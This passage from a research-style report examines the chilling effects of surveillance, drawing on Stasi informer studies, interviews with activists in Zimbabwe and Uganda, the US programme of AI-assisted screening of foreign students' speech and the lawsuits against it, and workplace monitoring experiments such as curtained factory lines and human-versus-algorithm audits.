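Self-employment is the outcome closest to experimentation, because someone who opened a garage in Leipzig in 1993 was trying something that might fail. But it is a poor measure of willingness to take risks. A new garage needs a loan, suppliers and customers, all of which depend on trust, and some people start a business only because nobody will hire them. Lichter and colleagues also tested risk aversion directly and found that surveillance had no effect on it. If that is right, people from heavily watched counties were as willing to take risks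 as anyone else, and something other than risk aversion kept them from starting businesses.

The self-employment estimate is also the least reliable in the study. It narrowly misses statistical significance under two stricter tests, and it is close to zero among the roughly 900 people who answered all the questions on trust and politics. The first version of the study, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), reported fewer patents per capita in heavily watched places, which would be better evidence about experimentation. But the team revised the study substantially before publication, and the abstract of the 2021 journal version no longer mentions patents.

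### A second look at the same people

*Big Brother Watches You (Even When He's Dead)* (D'Acunto, Schnorpfeil and Weber, 2022) used the same household survey and a very similar border comparison, but looked for conformity. One standard deviation more informers made people 3.7 percentage points less likely to report far-left or far-right views, which 14% reported on average. People from heavily watched counties went to church less often, although they were no less likely to be religious. They were also about a tenth less likely to have taken out a loan other than a mortgage. In 2018, they were more likely to say somebody had denounced them to the Stasi.

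This matters for the dispute between the deterrence and conformity accounts. The Stasi could not punish anyone after 1990, so a habit of conforming can explain why people avoided extreme politics in 2014, but a calculation about punishment can't. The evidence would be more convincing if D'Acunto and colleagues defined conformity more narrowly, since their definition includes eating meat and disliking the euro.

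The two studies also disagree. D'Acunto and colleagues found no link between surveillance and trust, and no significant effect on household income or on getting a degree. Lichter and colleagues found weak signs of more political extremism, while D'Acunto and colleagues found less extremism. D'Acunto and colleagues used only heads of household and followed them for longer, but a robust effect on trust should still appear in that sample. It seems safe to conclude that Stasi surveillance affected political life for years. The damage to trust and incomes is likely but less certain, and the exact figures deserve little weight.

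### Activists in Zimbabwe and Uganda

Household surveys reveal little about how surveillance changes people's daily behaviour, so other researchers have interviewed people who live under it. *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’* (Stevens, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews in Zimbabwe with one state security agent and eleven people whom the state had targeted, including human rights defenders, opposition politicians and media workers. *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) draws on 12 interviews in Zimbabwe and 32 in Uganda. The two teams share members and quote some of the same Zimbabweans, so the second article confirms the first only where the Ugandan interviewees give similar accounts.

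People in Zimbabwe and Uganda described weighing each post before publishing it, or writing and deleting it several times. Few had gone completely silent. One Ugandan kept appearing on television but started to "talk in parables" after nervous station owners asked for a milder tone. A Zimbabwean with a high public profile said that about a third of their tweets came from other people, including some in government, who were afraid to raise the subject themselves. Counting posts would not reveal the indirect speech or show that some tweets came from other people.

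People also avoided anyone who might be under surveillance. After the authorities abducted a Zimbabwean artist, companies stopped working with the artist's organisation and fewer people commented on its pages. A Ugandan said that even embassies kept their distance. Surveillance of one person can therefore isolate them from many people the state does not need to watch.

The worst damage was to trust among activists. One Zimbabwean said that three or four colleagues had reported being offered money for information. This person no longer left coffee unattended in the office kitchen for fear of poison. Another discovered that a romantic partner was a state agent. Activists responded by working only with people they already knew, which made their movements harder to infiltrate but kept them from growing. They held small demonstrations where they might once have organised big ones.

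Much of this surveillance combined digital and human methods. Labour is cheap in Zimbabwe, so the state can pay people to join WhatsApp groups and take screenshots. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because every member of a group can read its messages. The authorities also wanted people to know they were being watched. Police questioned one activist about social media posts when she came to give notice of a meeting, and the information minister announced that a "cyber-team" was constantly monitoring what people sent.

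These interviews show that the changes happen and how they spread from one person to the next, but not how common they are. Murray and colleagues chose people who had experienced surveillance or strongly suspected it, and who were trying to hold their governments to account, so the interviewees were far more exposed than ordinary citizens. But several people Stevens and colleagues approached declined or didn't answer, and the most frightened were probably among them.

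The interviews also can't separate the effects of surveillance from those of violence. Some of the Zimbabweans had survived abduction and torture, and would have had good reason to keep quiet even if nobody had read their messages. Murray and colleagues reply that researchers have found similar patterns in less repressive countries. In Britain, for example, police filming at anti-fracking protests put off local supporters, and landowners withdrew permission for camps after the police contacted them. This makes it less likely that torture explains everything, but it doesn't show how large the effect of surveillance is in those countries.

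### Informers compared with machines

Unlike an algorithm, an informer needs the target's trust, which may be the most important difference between Stasi surveillance and AI monitoring. Xu (2023) tested this difference directly in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*. In March 2019, 539 students at two Chinese universities read about a hypothetical university that moved students into a worse dormitory without refunding the difference in rent and threatened to punish protesters. Some then read that the university was using student informers, others that it was monitoring students digitally, and the rest that it did not know who was protesting. The main results come from 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading the scenario.

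Informers reduced trust in fellow residents by 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (23% of the average), while digital monitoring reduced it by 0.6 points (10%). Informers also greatly lowered students' opinion of the university authorities, but digital monitoring had no significant effect on it.

Yet digital monitoring deterred protest at least as well. Students initially expected about 44% of their hall to join an online complaint to the education ministry. Informers cut that expectation by 18 percentage points and digital monitoring by 16. Students' own willingness to join fell significantly only under digital monitoring, perhaps because the protest was online. Xu's analysis suggests that students held back mainly because they expected others to hold back, and that lower trust contributed little. Digital monitoring hardly affected what students would say to each other in person.

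The experiment probably exaggerates the difference in trust, because the informer scenario stressed betrayal and personal gain. But Xu found a similar pattern outside the experiment. In August 2015, explosions at the port of Tianjin killed 173 people, and online surveillance and censorship in China increased sharply. People who answered a national survey just after the explosions were less confident about speaking freely and petitioning the government than people who answered just before, but they trusted one another just as much. Xu suggests that the disaster itself reduced support for the regime, and it may also have caused some of the lost confidence.

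Automated monitoring can apparently stop people from acting together without making them hate the authorities or suspect their friends. That makes it easier to carry out because, as Xu points out, people have less reason to resist it.

### Whether the East German estimates carry over

One condition for applying these findings to AI monitoring is that the harm came from being watched, not from betrayal by friends. Xu's results suggest that betrayal matters a good deal for trust. Lichter and colleagues expect their findings on trust between people to be less relevant to electronic surveillance, though they think it could still damage trust in institutions. If East Germans lost income mostly because they distrusted other people, AI monitoring should cause smaller losses, unless it still relies on people to report each other, as in Zimbabwe's WhatsApp groups.

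The consequences would also have to be comparable. The Stasi could end someone's education and get their family into trouble, and most East Germans could not leave the country. An employee whose company scans chat logs can usually resign, and the company can't bar the employee's children from university. A government that uses AI to decide who gets a job, a visa or a university place is much closer to the East German case.

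Surveillance with a different purpose can have the opposite effect on the economy. In *Keeping an Eye on the Villain*, Feng, Ma and colleagues studied the spread of surveillance cameras in Chinese cities between 2014 and 2019. To isolate the effect of the cameras, they used the number of camera manufacturers each city already had. Crime fell faster in cities with denser networks. People there felt safer, reported more satisfaction with the government, and worked longer hours, especially women. Reported satisfaction is a dubious measure where people may be afraid to criticise the government, but the fall in crime and the longer hours are harder to dismiss. Cameras that catch thieves make it safer to go out to work, a benefit that Stasi informers did not provide. However, the cameras could increase employment and still discourage dissent and experimentation, which working hours don't measure.

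Finally, people would have to stay afraid. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, compared survey answers around two pilot surveillance projects in China. They concluded that digital surveillance makes people more compliant, but that the effect weakens as people get used to it and reassess the risk. East Germans had nearly forty years to get used to the Stasi, yet its effects outlasted it, probably in part because they kept seeing what happened to people it caught. If so, the long-run harm of AI monitoring will depend heavily on how often people visibly lose jobs or careers because of it.

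## AI screening of foreign students' and academics' speech in the United States

In early 2025 the US government began searching, reportedly with the help of AI, for foreign students and academics who had spoken up for the Palestinians, and made several well-publicised arrests. The threat extended to anyone without citizenship, because the government can revoke a student's visa and, in some circumstances, deport a lawful permanent resident (green card holder).

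### What officials have said about the AI

On 6 March 2025, senior State Department officials told Axios (*Scoop*, 2025) that Secretary of State Marco Rubio was launching "Catch and Revoke", an effort that included AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts. The reviewers were looking mainly for sympathy with terrorism after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and students could lose their visas over posts that looked "pro-Hamas". Officials also planned to check arrest records, lawsuits by Jewish students and news reports about demonstrations.

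Those anonymous briefings are still the best evidence that the government used AI for this. The Intercept (2025) called the exact tools a mystery.

The United Auto Workers (UAW), the Communications Workers of America (CWA) and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) make broader claims in a lawsuit. Their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government uses AI and other automated tools to watch the online speech of every visa holder in the country. Some of their evidence shows only what the software could do. Immigration and Customs Enforcement justified buying tools from the company Penlink by writing that manual searches could not find the same patterns and links, but that doesn't show that anyone used the tools to choose whose visa to revoke. Similarly, the unions argue that the government's systems have the capacity to process the posts of all 55 million US visa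 holders.

Compulsory social media checks on visa applicants are better documented than AI screening. In May 2025, the State Department tried out stricter vetting on visa applicants going to Harvard. It extended the vetting to all applicants for student and exchange visas in June, and to applicants for H-1B skilled-worker visas in December. These checks do not necessarily involve AI, because a consular officer can do them with an ordinary web browser.

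In late March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the government had revoked at least 300 visas, mostly from students and visitors, according to a Brookings report quoted in *The Trump Administration's Increased Use of Social Media Surveillance* (Schneier, 2025). Rubio suggested that most of these cases involved pro-Palestinian protests. This early count doesn't show how many of the cases began with AI. In October 2025, the State Department also revoked six people's visas over comments about the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

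### How officials chose their targets

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association (MESA) sued in March 2025 to stop the arrests and deportations. At the nine-day trial in their case, AAUP v. Rubio, that July, senior officials had to explain under oath how they found people. AAUP's *Plaintiffs-Appellees’/Cross-Appellants’ Principal and Response Brief* (2026) describes in detail a process that did not involve AI.

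Investigators at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started with lists of suspected protesters. More than 5,000 names came from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles people it considers antisemitic, anti-Israel or anti-American. A group of analysts called the "Tiger Team" wrote reports on about 200 protesters. Andre Watson, a senior DHS official, approved every referral he received and sent it to the State Department. John Armstrong, the top official in the department's consular bureau, decided whether to revoke visas, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio decided cases involving green card holders.

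Armstrong had no formal guidance on what counted as antisemitism or support for terrorism. He testified that calling Israel an "apartheid state" or denouncing Zionism could be grounds for deportation. One file concerned Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University who had co-written an op-ed criticising the university's response to student resolutions on divestment. State Department staff noted that DHS had supplied no evidence of antisemitic activity or public support for a terrorist organisation. Armstrong still revoked her visa and wrote "actions, not words" in the margin.

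People did all of this work, starting from unverified accusations, and the reviewers still approved a weak case. They would probably have approved more weak cases if AI had given them more names.

### What the professors gave up

After the arrests, Nadje Al-Ali, a green-card holder and professor of Middle East studies at Brown University, stopped signing open letters, attending protests and helping students negotiate with the university. She also cancelled trips abroad, turned down a public leadership role and dropped research projects on Palestine. Two other AAUP members, Megan Hyska and Bernhard Nickel, gave up public writing, open letters and protests.

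This is unusually good evidence of a chilling effect because the witnesses named specific things they had stopped doing, and the judge believed them. It doesn't show how many others reacted the same way, because the plaintiffs chose the witnesses and the most frightened people were unlikely to volunteer to testify against the government.

The associations also said that many noncitizens had left AAUP and that some who stayed attended online meetings with their cameras off. MESA, which has just over 2,000 individual members, expected to end the year with roughly 200 fewer members than it had forecast, a shortfall of about 10%. Scholars may have let their membership lapse for other reasons, though, and the forecast may have been too high.

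On 30 September 2025, Judge William Young ruled that officials had a policy of arresting, detaining and deporting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian advocacy. He found that they wanted to make an example of a few people to frighten the rest into silence. He held that the policy violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids arbitrary decisions by federal agencies.

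In January 2026 Young declared the policy unlawful and set it aside, but did not issue the injunction the plaintiffs wanted. AAUP's *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars* nevertheless described the decision as an order to stop the arrests and deportations. Young also imposed a "sanction" that would let members of the two associations quickly challenge any harmful change to their immigration status. The appeals court suspended the sanction in April, and the plaintiffs did not object.

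Both sides have appealed, filed their briefs and are waiting for a date for oral argument, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*. The plaintiffs still want an injunction because the government denies that the policy exists, so the government may not change anything after a court cancels it. They say noncitizens on campus are still afraid to speak.

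### The unions' survey

The three unions sued in October 2025. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represents them, published results from a survey of their members. beSpacific's *Labor Unions, EFF Sue Trump Administration to Stop Ideological Surveillance* reproduces the finding that, among noncitizen members who knew about the surveillance programme, over 80% in the UAW and over 40% in the CWA said they had changed what they did online. The shares were lower when citizens were included.

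According to EFF, respondents most often changed what they posted about the Trump administration and its policies. Many also became less active offline, for instance by avoiding rallies or keeping their union membership private. One member decided not to report wage theft. This single case shows how fear of being punished for political speech can also stop people from reporting wrongdoing at work.

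The percentages cover only respondents who had heard of the programme. If half of the noncitizen UAW respondents had heard of it, for example, 80% of that half would be 40% of the whole group. Members who were worried about surveillance were also more likely to answer, and "changed" can mean anything from making an account private to giving up politics. The survey shows that many members reacted to the programme, but it can't be used to estimate what share of foreign students or workers did.

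On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the unions' case and ordered the government to answer the complaint by 16 October. The court has not granted the unions any relief, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. A judge considering a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the unions have not yet had to prove that the AI programme works as they describe.

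### Proving the injury

Plaintiffs need standing before a federal court will consider whether surveillance is lawful. They have to show that they have suffered or will soon suffer a concrete injury, that the defendant caused it, and that a ruling could help. The activists in Laird v. Tatum and the lawyers and journalists in Clapper v. Amnesty International both failed this test, and in Clapper the Supreme Court required a future injury to be "certainly impending".

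In *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*, Eddington (2026) calls this a closed loop because the government keeps secret the facts that plaintiffs must prove. Eddington concludes that Congress will have to solve the problem.

The new plaintiffs had an advantage over those in Clapper because officials had publicised the threat. Rubio promised on X to revoke the visas and green cards of "Hamas supporters", and President Trump called the arrest of Mahmoud Khalil, a Columbia University graduate with a green card, the first of many. The plaintiffs could also point to people the government had already punished for the same kind of speech.

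They also relied on more favourable precedents. In Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus (2014), the Supreme Court let plaintiffs sue before being prosecuted if they faced a credible threat of prosecution for speech they intended to make. In First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport (April 2026), it accepted that an "objectively reasonable" chill can be an injury. This is much easier to show than certain punishment, because the test is whether a sensible person in the same position would hold back.

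Having associations as plaintiffs also helped. A frightened student can let a union or professional association sue instead, which avoids the problem the activists faced in Laird, where their own lawsuit counted against them. The associations also claimed their own injuries, such as lost members and staff time spent answering anxious questions.

The government argued in AAUP v. Rubio that the members' fears were subjective and unreasonable because it had not targeted any of them. It also argued that a ruling against the policy would not help, because the underlying immigration laws would remain in force. AAUP answered that its members had spoken freely under the same laws until the policy began. This is a before-and-after comparison, like the one in the Wikipedia study, and it is fairly convincing here because the witnesses explained why their behavior had changed.

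Hellerstein's decision that the unions have standing matters more for AI monitoring, because the unions are challenging the surveillance as well as the punishment. But they describe the surveillance, public threats and arrests as parts of one programme, so the decision doesn't establish that a chill from surveillance alone would be enough for standing. If the government screened posts quietly and never announced why it had refused a visa, Clapper would probably be an obstacle to plaintiffs' standing again.

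In August 2026 a judge in California let another suit proceed, this one by the Stanford Daily student newspaper and two foreign students. A month earlier, a judge in Washington, DC, had temporarily blocked a State Department policy after finding that it had probably targeted people for their views and work on social media content moderation, according to Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy*. That policy could discourage research as well as protest.

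### The government's case for screening

Governments have good reason to check whether people who want to live in their country support violence, and public posts are an obvious source. A senior State Department official told Axios that it would be "negligent" to ignore public information that AI tools could help examine. Tens of thousands of students write too many posts for staff to read without such tools. A 1952 law lets the secretary of state revoke visas, and Rubio has argued that it allows the deportation of people whose presence could seriously harm US foreign policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge finds Trump officials unlawfully targeted noncitizens for deportation over Gaza protests*.

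Officials also thought the previous administration had been lax. They looked at 100,000 people in the student visa system since October 2023 and found no revocations after an arrest or a suspension from university. But that finding supports matching visa records with police and university records, which doesn't require software to read anyone's opinions.

Screening might also help some people speak. Jewish students who have been harassed may feel freer to express their views if the government removes foreign students who threaten them. Similarly, some women in Penney's survey expected to share more online under a law against cyberbullying. This argument justifies acting against threats and harassment, but not punishing an op-ed about divestment. If officials had published a narrow rule against inciting violence and required evidence before acting, law-abiding students would have had much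 less reason to delete their posts.

### Monitoring, arrests or both

The effects of the monitoring are hard to separate from those of the arrests because the two began almost together. Axios revealed the AI reviews on 6 March 2025, and federal agents arrested Khalil two days later. Before the arrest, Axios reported that student visa holders were starting to avoid protests critical of Israel, but it gave no figures. This suggests that threats and executive orders had some effect by themselves.

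What people gave up offers some clues about what they feared. Deleting old posts, as many of the unions' members did, makes sense mainly for someone who expects the government to look for such posts, while cancelling a trip abroad makes more sense for someone who fears trouble at the border. The AAUP began receiving many questions from noncitizen members soon after the arrests of Khalil, Öztürk and others, so the arrests clearly contributed to their worry.

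The survey also supports this. Noncitizens in both unions knew about the surveillance, but those in the UAW were about twice as likely to have changed what they did online. The UAW represents about 120,000 workers in higher education, where the best-known arrests took place, while the CWA also covers industries such as telecommunications and manufacturing. If knowing about the monitoring were enough to change people's behavior, the gap should have been smaller. However, the unions say the surveillance also concentrates on people at universities, who may post more about politics anyway.

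Penney's ranking of personal threats as the most chilling condition is also consistent with this. Penney said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, that mass surveillance chills people more when they have reason to believe that they or their group are targets. A public arrest gives such a reason to everyone who shares the arrested person's views and immigration status.

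On the deterrence account, monitoring and punishment multiply each other's effects. Suppose again that someone gains 5 units from speaking and loses 100 if punished. The table shows the expected loss from speaking, using invented numbers.

| Chance that officials notice | They punish one in five cases they notice | They punish every case they notice |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 2 |
| 20% | 4 | 20 |

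If a person would stay silent only when monitoring increases and punishment also becomes harsher, reversing either change would end the silence, so it would be pointless to ask what share of it each one caused. If the conformity account is right, though, some of the silence would continue after the arrests stopped.

The actual risk of punishment was small for most foreign students. DHS was reportedly searching the social media histories of about 1.5 million of them, so even if Rubio's first 300 revocations had all been student visas, they would have affected one student in 5,000. The risk was much higher for visible protesters. The Tiger Team's roughly 200 reports equal about 4% of the 5,000 names from Canary Mission, and the share would be higher if the list excluded US citizens, whom the government could not deport.

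The arrests probably did more to silence people than the monitoring did, and AI may have had little to do with choosing the best-known targets. But reports of AI screening could have spread fear to more people. A student who had never led a protest or appeared on Canary Mission had little reason to worry about the Tiger Team, but could reasonably worry about software that might read every student's account.

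## Experiments on monitored workers

The effects of monitoring are easier to separate from those of punishment in workplaces than they were for the foreign students. An employer can change how closely it watches workers without changing the penalties, and researchers can sometimes randomly choose which workers it watches.

### Curtains in a phone factory

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a plant in southern China with 14,000 workers, then the world's second largest mobile phone factory. Its managers thought visibility was essential. They had a clear view across enormous factory floors, hat colours showed everyone's job and rank, and computers reported output and defects in real time.

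Bernstein would have stood out on the factory floor, so three undergraduates who had grown up in China joined the assembly lines as ordinary recruits. Only three senior managers knew who they were. Their co-workers soon taught them to do many tasks the official way when a manager or customer was in sight and a quicker way the rest of the time. One student estimated that the workers' method of applying barcode stickers was at least four times as fast as the official one. Some lines had more workers than the rules allowed, and the extra workers were sent to a rest area when someone important visited. One junior supervisor wrote 240 units on the line's whiteboard every hour without looking at the computer.

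The workers were paid a flat rate per shift, so they earned nothing extra from these tricks. They hid the tricks partly to stay out of trouble and partly because explaining them took too much effort. A nine-year veteran of the factory said people who heard about a better method would ask how much it was worth, and workers didn't have the data to answer. The suggestion boxes on every line stayed empty. Lines often slowed down when managers watched, because everyone switched to the official methods.

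Bernstein had planned to test the effect of more visibility. But when engineers hung a curtain between two lines to separate the experiment, a worker said they could be much more productive if curtains closed off the whole line. Bernstein tested that idea instead. Two randomly chosen lines, each with a day crew and a night crew, worked behind curtains for five months in 2009, while 28 other crews making nearly the same product worked as before.

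| Defect-free units per hour | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtained crews | 216.0 | 240.0 | +24.0 |
| Other crews | 219.1 | 218.2 | −0.9 |

The difference between the two changes is about 25 units an hour, or 12% of the curtained crews' earlier output. It falls to 7 or 8% after allowing for lasting differences between individual lines. In Bernstein's most cautious analysis, which uses one figure for each crew before the curtains and one after, the gain is 21 units, with a standard error of 9.6 and a 95% range of roughly 2 to 40. The curtains very probably helped, but four curtained crews are too few to estimate the gain precisely.

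People sometimes work harder just because they know they are in an experiment. Bernstein argues against this explanation because the night shift thought the curtains were there for the day shift, and its output rose even more. Crews swapped between days and nights about once a month, which weakens this argument because they could have found out otherwise. The length of the gain is more convincing, because it lasted for five months and the novelty should have worn off by then.

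### Why the hidden workers tried more things

The workers attributed the gain about equally to three changes: they could fix small problems on the spot, they could try out ideas before having to explain them to management, and fewer people interrupted them. In the first week, the students on the lines listed 16 innovations, some new and others that workers had been waiting for a chance to try.

The computers that tested the devices showed error messages in English. Most workers couldn't read them, so they stopped and waited for an engineer, even when the message only meant to try again. On the first day behind the curtain, a junior supervisor asked everyone to copy down the messages they didn't understand. A manager who spoke English helped translate them, and the supervisor posted the translations next to the computer. Workers also used quiet periods to learn each other's jobs, which would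 previously have drawn attention.

Their reasons fit the deterrence account. One worker said they would experiment "as long as the consequences aren't so great". A supervisor explained that an outsider who saw them depart from the posted procedure while dealing with a fault would blame the departure for the fault. A new method is often slow or clumsy at first, so someone who walks past on the first day sees it at its worst. The curtain let workers keep a new method out of sight until they had results to show.

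Managers could still see those results. The computers kept reporting output and defects, and engineers still dealt with serious faults. After about a month, analysts noticed that the curtained lines were doing better, and many people went inside to find out why. The experiment supports giving a team some privacy in how it works while its employer still measures what it produces. Software that records people as they work, like Meta's programme for recording employees' computer use, takes that privacy away.

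Some of the gain came from fewer interruptions rather than reduced fear. Before the curtains went up, passing engineers and managers would chat with workers and play with the devices. If the workers' rough division into thirds is right, privacy to adjust and experiment raised output by perhaps 5 to 8%.

Bernstein could not take the curtains down to see whether output fell, because the busy season had begun and the factory then changed its products. The study also covers a single site, and the curtains hid groups whose members could still see one another, so privacy for individuals might work differently. Bernstein cites a study by Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti, who found that supermarket cashiers worked faster when in sight of faster colleagues.

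Workers also use workarounds under newer systems. Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, interviewed 16 workers at Amazon warehouses, where software tracks productivity through handheld devices and barcodes. These workers also used what they called "tricks". The phone workers could recognise a manager's hat from far away and switch methods in time, but workers tracked by a scanner get no such warning because it is always recording. They have to fool the system all day or give up the trick, even if it would have helped their employer.

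### Software compared with a human supervisor

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) describes four experiments, with 1,195 people in total, that tested whether people react differently when an algorithm rather than a human monitors them.

Two of the experiments gave students real work to do. They met in groups on Zoom and thought up themes for a theme park, while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored them. The AI was actually a Zoom account the researchers had created. After three minutes, each group received a message saying it wasn't producing enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone listing attractions for the park.

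In the first of these experiments, the assistant came and went and gave the message aloud, while the AI account stayed in the meeting and sent the message in writing. Schlund and Zitek removed these differences when they repeated the experiment.

| Experiment | Outcome | Human monitoring | Algorithmic monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 157 students | Ideas per student | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| | Criticised the monitoring | 6.6% | 30.9% |
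| Repeat, 117 students | Ideas per student | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| | Criticised the monitoring | 0% | 11.7% |
| | Sense of autonomy, from 1 to 7 | 4.6 | 3.9 |

Students who thought an AI was watching produced 27% fewer ideas for a roller coaster in the original experiment and 20% fewer in the repeat. This large effect may not be a chilling effect, because fear should mainly suppress ideas that could get someone into trouble, and ideas for a roller coaster carry no such risk. The students' reduced sense of autonomy statistically accounted for their extra complaints but not for the drop in ideas. Schlund and Zitek suggest that the AI may have made the students uneasy or broken their concentration.

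The students under algorithmic monitoring complained more, which is evidence that people dislike such monitoring and points away from a chilling effect. They had nothing to lose by criticising it in a feedback form, and they may also have found it rude to criticise a research assistant but not a piece of software.

In the remaining experiments, people recalled or imagined being monitored. The 107 people who recalled being monitored by a person or an AI remembered feeling less autonomy and a stronger desire to resist under the AI. Another 814 people imagined working in a call centre where either a person or an algorithm would review a sample of their calls. Some read that the reviews were meant to evaluate their performance, and others that they were meant to provide feedback to help them develop.

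| Average on a scale from 1 to 7 | Human, to evaluate | Algorithm, to evaluate | Human, to develop | Algorithm, to develop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of autonomy | 2.85 | 2.49 | 3.03 | 3.18 |
| Intention to quit | 4.92 | 5.20 | 4.55 | 4.34 |

When the purpose was evaluation, people felt less autonomy under the algorithm than under the human evaluator. They were also slightly more inclined to quit, but that difference was just short of statistical significance. When the purpose was development, neither difference was significant, and both favoured the algorithm. Changing the algorithm's purpose from evaluation to development reduced the intention to quit by 0.86 points, about three times the gap between the algorithm and the human evaluator.

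None of the four experiments included an unmonitored group, so they can't show whether the AI suppressed ideas or the human assistant encouraged them. Schlund and Zitek also collected their data before the release of ChatGPT, and people who now use AI every day may find it less unsettling.

Other researchers have found the opposite preference. *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) reports five experiments in which people accepted tracking more readily when only technology was involved, because they worried less about what others would think of them. Raveendhran and Fast argue that people mind tracking less when they experience it as feedback rather than control. This is compatible with the call centre results, because people who get private feedback from software don't have to face anyone's disapproval, whereas workers graded by software for an employer have to worry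 that it will misread them.

Many workplace systems also send their findings to a manager, so employees may worry that the software will misunderstand them and that the manager will judge them for it. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) argue that loss of context is central to how workers respond to algorithmic surveillance. Their three-wave survey of European online crowdworkers linked such surveillance to lower trust, a weaker sense of fairness and greater privacy concerns.

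### Cheating under observation

Monitoring may increase misconduct, which would weaken the case for accepting some lost ideas in exchange for better behavior. In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022), Thiel, Bonner and colleagues surveyed more than 100 employees and found more rule-breaking among those who were monitored. To rule out the possibility that employers simply monitor people who misbehave, the researchers gave tasks to 200 US employees and told half of them that they would be working under electronic surveillance. That half was more likely to cheat, according to Advisory Board's *Why intensive employee monitoring can actually backfire* (2022).

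Their explanation is that people who feel controlled lose their sense of agency and feel less responsible for what they do. Fair treatment by the employer weakened the effect. In an interview with Brink News, Thiel said that employee deviance, as defined in the research, includes everything from sabotage and theft to lateness and slacking. By this definition, the workers in the phone factory who ignored the posted procedures were also deviant, although they were helping their employer. A company that tries to stop every departure from the rules may lose the useful ones while some harmful ones continue.

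*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) tested whether being checked by a human or an algorithm affects whether people lie. Each of 170 students at Paderborn University in Germany drew a numbered card in private and reported the number. One winner per session would receive €15 times the number they reported, so a student who drew a 2 could claim a 6 and hope for €90 instead of €30. The researchers could tell who lied because 95 of the 100 cards were 2s.

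Each winner's report went through a check, carried out either by the experimenter or by a computer. The chance of a penalty was the same in both cases:

(reported number − true number) ÷ 10

A student who reported a 2 as a 6 had a 40% chance of a penalty that cut the prize to €15. The expected prize was 0.6 × €90 + 0.4 × €15 = €60, twice the €30 for an honest report. About half of the students knew these rules. The others knew only that a human or a machine would decide whether to check the report and whether to reduce the prize.

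| Who checked | Rules | Honest | Exaggerated a little | Claimed a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Disclosed | 52.1% | 35.4% | 12.5% |
| Machine | Disclosed | 51.2% | 39.0% | 9.7% |
| Human | Secret | 60.5% | 18.6% | 20.9% |
| Machine | Secret | 42.1% | 10.5% | 47.4% |

Students who knew the rules behaved almost identically whether a human or a machine checked them. Among those who did not know the rules, nearly half of the students checked by a machine told the biggest lie possible, compared with a fifth of those checked by a human. The overall share of students who lied did not differ significantly between the four groups.

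Protte and Mir Djawadi based their main test on how far the liars exaggerated, which left only 39 people in the comparison between human and machine under secret rules. The result is only just significant. A rough calculation that includes the honest students also gives a significant difference in the share who claimed a 6, so the result doesn't depend on leaving them out.

The bigger lies under secret rules fit the model by Daymude and colleagues, in which people partly hold back their dissent only when punishment is proportional to it. Students who knew that the risk grew with the size of the lie often told small ones. The others had no reason to believe that a small lie was safer. This doesn't explain why the machine made such a difference under secret rules. Perhaps people care less about how they look to a machine than to a person. Alain Cohn and colleagues, whom Protte and Mir Djawadi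 cite, found that people cheated more with machines than with humans when nobody could catch them.

So secret rules don't always make people more cautious, although the earlier reasoning about silence suggested they would. But these students were lying for money in a single anonymous session. An employee who criticises a manager risks their salary and usually has less to gain.

### Average effects on performance and stress

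A 2022 New York Times investigation found that eight of the ten largest private US employers tracked individual workers' productivity, often in real time, according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*. In 2026, Burger King announced Patty, an AI chatbot built into staff headsets that tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you.

Studies have found little sign that monitoring generally makes people work better. A 2022 meta-analysis by the management researcher Daniel Ravid combined studies of more than 23,000 people in laboratories and workplaces, including call centres, offices and police forces. It found no correlation between how much employers monitored people and how well they performed. Monitoring tended to increase stress, even when it was subtle or incidental. In a 2024 study of more than 3,500 Canadian workers, those who felt that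 their employer was watching them reported more pressure and less autonomy.

A correlation of zero can hide large effects in opposite directions, since monitoring might make a lazy worker try harder and a conscientious one resentful. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes a field experiment that allowed for both. A US telemarketing company paid its callers bonuses for pledges to a charity, phoned some of the donors to check, and deducted any false pledges it found. The researchers made the checks look laxer than they were to see which of the 768 callers would take advantage. They proposed that some workers cheat whenever they would benefit, while others hold back out of loyalty to their employer. Strict monitoring may weaken that loyalty.

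Cornelius König, a psychologist who reviewed the research in 2025, also found little evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance. He thinks one reason is that people work harder for a while, then get used to being monitored and return to their normal habits. Body cameras on police officers don't seem to change behaviour much in the long run either. If people also stop worrying about monitoring, its chilling effects should fade, as some of the reactions to the Snowden disclosures did. But chilling effects can persist despite long exposure. Many workers at the Chinese factory had done the same job in full view for months or years, and they still hid their best methods and taught newcomers to do the same.

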